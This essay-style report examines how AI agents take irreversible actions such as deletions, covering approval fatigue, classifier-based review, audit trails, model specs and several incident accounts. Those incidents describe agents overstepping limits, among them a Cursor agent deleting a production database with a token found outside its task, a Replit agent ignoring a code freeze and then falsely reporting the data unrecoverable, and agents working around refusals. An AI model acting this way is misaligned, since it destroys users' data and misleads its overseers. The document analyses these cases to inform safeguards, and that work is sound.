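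The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude classify each one using the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude labeled 0.8% of the calls irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It judged that 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

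The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figure is also an average over all calls, so it doesn't show how often people were involved in the irreversible ones. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

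Even if only a small share of an agent's actions are irreversible, they can affect many sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions, for a total of about 40. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they occurred at random, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share may be much lower.

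The label "irreversible" also depends on what a model can tell from a single call. If an agent changes a supplier's bank account number, the change looks reversible, but the agent can restore the old number only if something saved it, and the payment system may send money to the new account overnight. A delete command may hide an entry or destroy it, depending on settings that the conversation never mentions. The label can also be too pessimistic if the company has a backup that Claude doesn't know about. A label based on one call also misses a loss that builds up over 1,000 merges, each easy to reverse alone.

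The 0.8% is therefore a rough count of actions that look final, but a poor estimate of how much of an agent's work a company could undo. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and codebases preserve their history better than most records do. The share of actions that look final could be higher for agents that handle customers or payments.

### From approving steps to interrupting

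Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn this off, and Anthropic found that they did so more often with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one prompt and the next.)

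Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking each step to watching for trouble. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Interrupting an agent works well when the person can repair whatever it did in the meantime, but not for a permanent deletion, which takes a fraction of a second. Users also can't rely on the agent to stop by itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but only 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

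Some users supervise an agent more closely when its mistakes would affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent work without approvals on all his own code but checks each comment before it goes out when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him. He would lose some time to a mistake in his own files, but other people would see a mistaken comment before he could withdraw it.

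### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval protects a record only if somebody reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them properly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Testing whether reviewers are careful requires planting a harmful request and recording who notices it.

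Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers responded to an agent's permission prompts in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

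The decline during a session suggests fatigue, but the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They may have trusted the agent too much, or not cared what happened to a codebase that wasn't theirs. People protecting their own company's records might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was introducing a feature to replace the prompts. But these commands were obviously dangerous, while a request to delete a real supplier looks just like a request to delete a duplicate.

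The calculation of when review pays for the supplier list used a catch rate of nine mistakes in ten, which made reviewing a permanent deletion worth $90 per entry. Review would be worth $13.60 at the testers' average catch rate and $5 at the rate after 50 prompts, barely more than the $4 it costs. A manager who sends a clerk 1,000 separate requests would soon be paying for approvals that prevent very few mistakes.

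People seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. However, a plan often leaves out the details that determine whether a mistake is reversible. In Anthropic's study of sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A manager might approve a plan to "remove the duplicates" and leave the agent to choose between hiding and deleting them. It would be safer to approve a plan that lists the entries and names the command, and to have a program block anything not on the list.

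### Using a model as the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as a hard reset, the classifier also receives the current state of the codebase, so it can check whether any such work exists.

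The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

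Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

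Careful human review may be better than auto mode, but many users weren't doing it. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. For these users, auto mode's classifier is a clear improvement, even if it misses one dangerous command in ten. But its errors may share a cause, like those of a faulty matching rule, so if it can't detect one kind of harmful edit, it may allow that edit in every company that uses it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a company runs its services on) themselves.

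### Reviewing code that agents write

Software teams have long reviewed changes to shared code before accepting them. A developer or an agent makes changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main branch. A colleague reads the changes and approves them or asks for corrections. On hosting services such as GitHub, a team can make the main branch a protected branch and set it to block forced pushes and any changes that lack an approval or fail automatic tests. These rules apply whatever the agent intends, as long as the agent can't change them or approve its own work.

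*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how review changed at a software company after agents began writing most of its code, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

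| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Any automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can approve silently after reading a change carefully, but it seems more likely that reviewers had run out of time than that the code had stopped needing comments.

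*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows the same trend in data from 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so AI's role in writing the code doesn't fully explain the decline.

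He and colleagues found no such gap within their company. When they compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people were just as likely to review those labeled as AI-authored. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge, but went through no extra rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The studies differ on whether agents' code goes through more rounds, but both suggest that it takes up more of reviewers' time.

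Automated reviewers may not relieve the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who used AI for review still struggled with the volume of AI-written changes. Interviews suggested that teams adopted AI reviewers because they were already overloaded. AI review also adds work, since 89% of developers in the study said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

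### What a revert rate can miss

Despite the thinner review, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out some harm to quality.

One reason is that a rise in total pull requests can hide a rise in reverts. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by 1.8. If a developer used to make 100 pull requests, five of them reverts, that developer would now make 180, seven of them reverts. The share of reverts falls from 5% to 3.9%, but the team has two more failures to deal with.

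A second reason is that a team can revert only the errors it notices. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and the team finds half of them, so it reverts 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but people read less and find only a quarter, the team still reverts 2%, while undiscovered errors triple from two per 100 changes to six. At this company, people were reading less while the revert rate stayed low.

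Developers also often fix an error with a new change instead of reverting, particularly once other code depends on the faulty version. Reverting can't undo damage outside the code. If an agent's script deletes rows from the supplier database, reverting the script doesn't restore them. The revert rate may therefore be the same whether the company has lost no data or a month of it.

As with the supplier database, checking a random sample of changes would measure errors more directly. The company could also track incidents and how long each fault went unnoticed.

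### What an audit trail must hold

A pull request leaves behind the change, its author, the discussion and the name of whoever approved it. Many databases keep much less. The log that PostgreSQL uses for recovery holds every change to the data but not the reason for it or the person who authorized it. An audit trail has to hold enough for somebody to establish what happened and, where possible, reverse it. For one edit in the supplier database, it might contain:

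| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Duplicate-clearing agent, run 88 | Finding its other edits |
| Authority | Manager's approval to hide entry 4417 | Checking that the edit matches what the manager approved |
| Earlier state | The whole entry, including the bank account | Restoring the entry |
| Change | Entry 4417 hidden | Knowing what to reverse |
| Reason | Same tax number as entry 2093 | Judging whether the matching rule is faulty |
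| Time | 3 March, 10:42 | Tracing who used the record afterwards |

The log should name the agent itself as the actor. If the agent works through a clerk's account, its edits will be logged under the clerk's name, and nobody will be able to tell them from the clerk's own. The log should also include the run number, because a faulty rule affects a whole run. Anthropic has had difficulty linking API requests into sessions, so a company can't assume its model provider will be able to reconstruct a run later.

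The authority field should identify the exact action somebody approved. When Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, its user had authorized a deletion, and a log that recorded only "approved by user" would have made the action look legitimate. Recording how long each approval took would also help. If a clerk approved 40 deletions in a minute, the manager should treat them as unreviewed.

A log can show what caused a loss without providing a way to reverse it. If it records that the agent deleted entry 4417 at 10:42 but not what the entry contained, the company knows whom to ask about the missing supplier but still doesn't have the supplier's bank account number. Even a complete log can't recall a payment. The log is then mainly useful for showing which other entries the same run changed, so that people can correct them before anyone relies on them.

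Saving the earlier state can conflict with a company's duty to erase someone's personal data, because a log with the full earlier entry still contains that data. The company can store earlier states separately, limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period. It then keeps a lasting record that the deletion took place but can no longer reverse it, as the duty to erase requires.

The agent must not be able to alter the log, and neither should the people whose decisions it records. Otherwise a faulty or hijacked agent could remove the evidence along with the data, and an operator could rewrite an approval after an accident. Each entry usually goes straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If someone changes an old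 entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so someone outside that administrator's control should keep a copy of the latest one.

The log must also cover every way an agent can change a record. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra got around a refusal by writing directly to the database. A log kept by the application would have missed that edit, while one kept by the database could have captured it.

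An agent's own account of its work can't replace an audit trail. A language model produces its summary from whatever is in its context, and the summary may leave out a failed command or describe the planned action instead of what happened. Simpler programs have the same problem. When Wikipedia's CyberBot II malfunctioned, its edit summaries described the damage as repairs. Of the items in the table, only the reason has to come from the agent, and investigators should treat it as a claim to check. The software that carries out the edit can record the rest.

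### What written rules require

OpenAI trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), which tells them to take extra care with tool calls whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one of its examples, a user asks for help to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate.

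OpenAI has since revised the document and published another update in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the update similar to an earlier version in philosophy and practice, but criticized many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't help with difficult cases.

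Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses more directly when to act, wait or ask. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. In the supplier task, Claude would hide the doubtful entries, list them for the manager and continue, but stop before deleting any permanently.

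Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is more concerned with human control. It bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would rule out the workarounds that Sol often attempted in OpenAI's tests when something blocked its access. The draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

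All three documents depend on training, which doesn't always succeed. The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on the companies that build and use high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or claims for public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency called automation bias.

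Both articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that clears duplicate suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Anthropic opposes such requirements, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its experiment with planted commands supports this for routine steps. But being able to intervene is not enough when an action finishes instantly, so a rule requiring approval only for permanent deletions and similar actions would be easier to defend.

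Article 12 also leaves a gap for shared records, because it doesn't expressly require logs to contain a record's earlier state. A system could comply and still overwrite data that nobody can restore. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to notice an error in the record of a supplier that sends invoices every quarter, but an error in a land register may go unnoticed until the owner tries to sell.

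## Incidents in which agents and scripts deleted data

When an agent deletes something important, the owner often posts about it within hours. Unlike tests with planted data, these posts and the replies from the companies involved can show whether anyone recovered the data and how long it took. Most of these accounts come from one angry customer or one embarrassed company, so their details need checking against each other.

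### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.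 The agent then sent a single request, which took nine seconds and deleted a volume that held the live database and its backups.

The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could delete a database. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. In Railway's account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the sign-up steps didn't make clear which one to pick. Both agree that this token allowed far more than its job required. Railway kept a volume recoverable for 48 hours if someone deleted it through the dashboard, the website that people use, but deleted it at once if a program sent the request, as the agent did.

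Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters stood at its customers' counters. Railway then recovered the database, apparently from off-site backups it keeps for disasters such as a data-center failure.

News reports disagree about the date and the loss. Crane's post calls 23 April "the day before our incident" and places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, which makes it 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) implies that it happened on Saturday, the day Crane published the post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports "significant data loss", as Crane's first post did.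 But Crane later announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told the press that the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when the two of them made contact. According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, and most of the harm happened in between. Restoring Friday's data probably didn't complete the recovery, because customers had presumably been entering new bookings into the three-month-old copy.

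Crane could not have counted on this rescue. Another customer, who had wiped the contents of a database, asked for the same help on Railway's forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that the cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of loss. Whether a deletion can be reversed can therefore depend on the level at which it happens, which the agent sending the command may have no way to see.

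Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion is a soft deletion for 48 hours. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough time to undo the deletion.

### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

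It is unclear how the agent understood the situation when it deleted the data. Its best-documented error was telling Lemkin afterwards that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack found that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin tried it and, in a post quoted by LatestLY, wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) says instead that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The accounts agree that the data was recovered, and Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the rollback are both dated 18 July, so the recovery seems to have been quick.

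A false report that data is gone can also do harm. An owner who believes it may start rebuilding the data by hand, or give up looking for a copy and let the backup expire. If the agent with the supplier list reports that it has permanently deleted an entry, the manager should still ask the database administrator whether it can be recovered.

The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

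### GPT-5.6

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, users reported that it had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes two cases. In one, the agent cleared a user's database tables and then reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", tests that run a program together with its database. In the other, the investor Matt Shumer had given the agent full access to a Mac, and it erased almost all the files with a command that bypasses the Trash.

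Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team. The deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex with neither a sandbox to limit the files it could reach nor Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands. The agent tried to use the setting $HOME to define a temporary folder and then deleted $HOME by mistake.

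On a Mac, $HOME normally holds the path to the user's personal folder. A program can temporarily set it to an empty folder, to keep test files separate from real ones, and delete that folder afterwards. If $HOME has gone back to its normal value when the delete command runs, the command erases the user's real files. This is probably what happened, though Sottiaux's short statement does not include that detail.

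The explanation fits Shumer's case but not the cleared database tables, where the agent ran tests against a database it should not have touched. A sandbox that protects the home folder might not prevent that, because the agent could still reach a database over the network.

Sottiaux said the model shouldn't delete files like this even when users turn the protections off. OpenAI had seen similar overreach in its tests before release, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that instructions to be especially persistent make the overreach worse. OpenAI promised a full post-mortem within days, new safeguards, revised instructions for the model and prompts steering users toward safer settings, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. OpenAI's president contacted Shumer to offer help, but the reports don't establish whether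 either user recovered anything.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, points out that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

The project was software for analyzing past prices of stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs and the first 10 went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test its repairs without touching the originals. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

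The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent's script treated them as ordinary folders and deleted what it found in them. The log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the mirror.

The agent then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so watching the agent closely would not have helped much. Even a person who noticed within ten seconds could have lost thousands of files.

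The script also deleted files in the project's Git folder, which the developer could otherwise have used to restore the project. InternetUA reports that Git's index, its list of file names, survived but the saved contents did not, so Git could list thousands of files that it could no longer restore. The developer had no current copy on another machine. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows' automatic snapshots, but there is no report that either worked.

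Ten successful jobs were weak evidence that the eleventh would succeed, because only the eleventh required deleting a folder full of links. Similarly, correctly changing 500 supplier addresses is weak evidence that an agent can merge suppliers safely.

### A television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

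The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI deleted the reality show's season (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). It blames human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). The season needs a complete re-edit and will air in 2027.

TV4 gave its explanation on the record, while Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so the case should not count as an agent's deletion unless better evidence appears. Both accounts leave little doubt that the backup was missing when people needed it. The raw footage presumably survived, since nobody could re-edit it otherwise. The loss is therefore months of work and a place in the schedule.

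### Atlassian's script

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, had a larger accident in April 2022 that involved no AI. Its review of the outage is more detailed than anything published about the agents' deletions.

Engineers wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. One team was supposed to give another the IDs of the app on each site, but gave the IDs of the sites instead. The deletion API accepted either kind of ID and deleted whatever it referred to, without a warning. A script run with those IDs permanently deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

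A colleague had reviewed the engineers' change, but checked which command the script called and not the list of numbers. The engineers had also tried the script on 30 live sites first. That trial succeeded because its list, prepared before the misunderstanding, contained the right numbers. The engineers hadn't yet received the later list, so the trial could not test it. The supplier list would carry the same risk if the manager approved a batch of ten and someone then supplied the remaining 990 entries from a different file.

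Atlassian had backups, but its databases held many customers' data together. It couldn't restore a whole database from backup without erasing other customers' recent work, and it had no automatic way to restore hundreds of sites individually. The first customers got their sites back after three days and the last after about two weeks. Most lost no more than a few minutes of data. The deletion also removed some of the contact details Atlassian needed to tell customers what had happened.

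All the data that mattered was recoverable, yet some customers lost access for longer than PocketOS did. A company needs to know whether backups exist and how long restoration takes when 800 customers need it at once.

### Which failures are peculiar to agents

Several of these mistakes are old. Programmers have long written scripts that follow a link out of the folder they were meant to clean, or that delete the wrong folder because a setting has changed. Atlassian's engineers confused two kinds of identification number despite a review and a trial. An ordinary script can also delete data as fast as an agent can.

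The PocketOS deletion is different because nobody had planned to delete anything. A script deletes only what its author wrote it to delete, so a reviewer can find the dangerous line beforehand. The Cursor agent added the deletion to its task when it met an obstacle, then searched for a credential that would allow it. Such an agent can use any credential it can read, so an administrator who considers only the ones it was given would underestimate its access.

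Agents also receive restrictions in ordinary language and can fail to follow them, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze. Crane's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions both forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but the agent ran one anyway. Scripts don't take such instructions, so their operators usually rely on permissions from the start.

Repairing a mistake introduces further risks. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices an error stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to undo an error mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it. The agent in the 48,000-file case did stop and alert its user, so agents don't always keep going. Railway also has a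 reason to stress the agent's part in an accident that Railway's own API allowed.

As the Replit incident shows, an agent can give a fluent but wrong explanation of what happened and what is recoverable, whereas a failed script might print an error message or nothing at all.

### What incident reports can't establish

Crane presented the agent's explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken, as a written confession. The model generated it from a conversation that already contained the rules, the damage and the accusation, so like any agent's account of its own work, it needs to be checked before it is treated as a diagnosis. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of such details. Railway's records can confirm which token the agent used and which command it sent, but not that it "guessed". The agent also called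 the deletion irreversible, which turned out to be false.

Owners can also blame the wrong program. One developer reported on GitHub that Claude Code kept resetting a codebase and destroying uncommitted work, then discovered that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running. Without that correction, the report would have looked much like the others.

Even accurate reports don't show how often agents delete data by mistake. Ten complaints about a product would mean a failure rate of one in 1,000 if it had carried out 10,000 deletions, but one in a million if it had carried out 10 million. People rarely post about an agent that deleted the right files or asked first. They also rarely post about a mistake they reversed in a minute, so the published cases probably make deletions look harder to undo than they usually are.

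Larger collections have the same problem. Cyera, which counted 188 cases, sells data-security products and benefits when such accidents look common. Its collection can illustrate the kinds of accident that happen, but it is not a random sample. Chandler reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank with no such product to sell, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026. These cover any covert, deceptive or unrequested action by an AI system, so most may not involve deletion.

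These cases are also unusually easy to notice, because losing a database stops work within minutes. Less visible errors, such as wrongly merging two suppliers or making a wrong entry in an official registry, are seldom reported in the news, even if together they do more damage.

### What would have stopped or limited each loss

In each case, a fairly ordinary measure would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse. None of these measures depends on the agent's judgment, although better judgment would also have helped. Confirmation by a person appears only once in the table because it would have worked only if the person had noticed that the target was wrong, and a reviewer at Atlassian did not notice.

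| Case | What came back | What would have stopped or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | All of it, according to the founder and the host, after about two days | A token that could change only domains, or a 48-hour soft deletion in the API |
| Replit, July 2025 | The data, apparently within a day | A separate development database, with no write access to the live one during the freeze |
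| GPT-5.6, files on a Mac, July 2026 | Not established | A sandbox limited to the project folder, and a backup elsewhere |
| GPT-5.6, database tables, July 2026 | Not established | Test credentials that cannot reach the live database |
| Claude Code, 48,000 files, September 2026 | Not established | Write access to the mirror only, a person's check of the full list of files before deletion, or a current copy on another machine |
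| Television season, October 2026 (AI's role denied) | Not the finished edit | A backup that someone had tested by restoring from it |
| Atlassian, April 2022 (no AI) | Nearly everything, after up to two weeks | An API that rejects the wrong kind of number, or soft deletion of sites |

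## Registry errors that others acted on before correction

Banks, courts and computer programs treat registry entries as settling facts such as who owns a house or whether a person is alive, and they often act on a new entry without checking it. A wrong entry can therefore do serious harm before it is corrected, even when the correction itself takes seconds.

### The Amazon Web Services outage

The domain name system (DNS) is an internet registry where programs look up a service's name to get the numeric addresses of machines that can respond. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, uses automatic programs to keep the DNS records current for DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services depend on.

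AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how those programs emptied an important record on 19 October 2025. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up plans that list which machines should answer to each name. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, write the plans into DNS. Two of the copies, called A and B here, got in each other's way:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
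2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and B quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. A reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote B's plan with its own, which was now old. A had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. B ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted A's plan, although that plan was now in use.
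5. The deletion removed every address for the name and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan.

Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name could no longer connect. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers traced it to DNS 50 minutes later. They had to repair the record by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as DNS answers cached on other machines expired.

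Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical server to be able to start new machines there. Many leases lapsed while DynamoDB was unreachable, and when EC2 tried to renew them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but EC2 was not back to normal until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS record was corrected. Some customers' data-analysis systems stayed down until early the next morning. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

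These were conventional programs, but an agent could easily make the same mistake. It might read a registry entry, spend ten minutes on another part of its task, and then write a change based on what it had read. The conditional update that Waghmare and Sufi tested in SQLite avoids this by checking the current value when it writes. In the AWS case, A should have written its plan only if the plan in place was still older, and B should have checked that a plan was not in use before deleting it. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

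### Left-pad and the withdrawal of packages

Software developers build programs largely from packages, reusable pieces of code that they download from a registry. In March 2016, the developer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. According to npm, Koçulu then withdrew 273 packages without warning. One of them was left-pad, a few lines of code for padding text, which many thousands of projects used directly or through other packages. Hundreds of attempts to download it began failing every minute.

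Within ten minutes, another developer published an identical package as version 1.0.0. This compensated for the loss of the original, but many projects still failed because they requested version 0.0.3 specifically. npm doesn't normally let anyone publish the same version twice, so its staff restored 0.0.3 from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

Under npm's current rules, a developer can withdraw a new package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can undo a withdrawal or reuse the version number. If a package doesn't meet the conditions, its developer can deprecate it instead, which leaves it available but warns anyone who downloads it.

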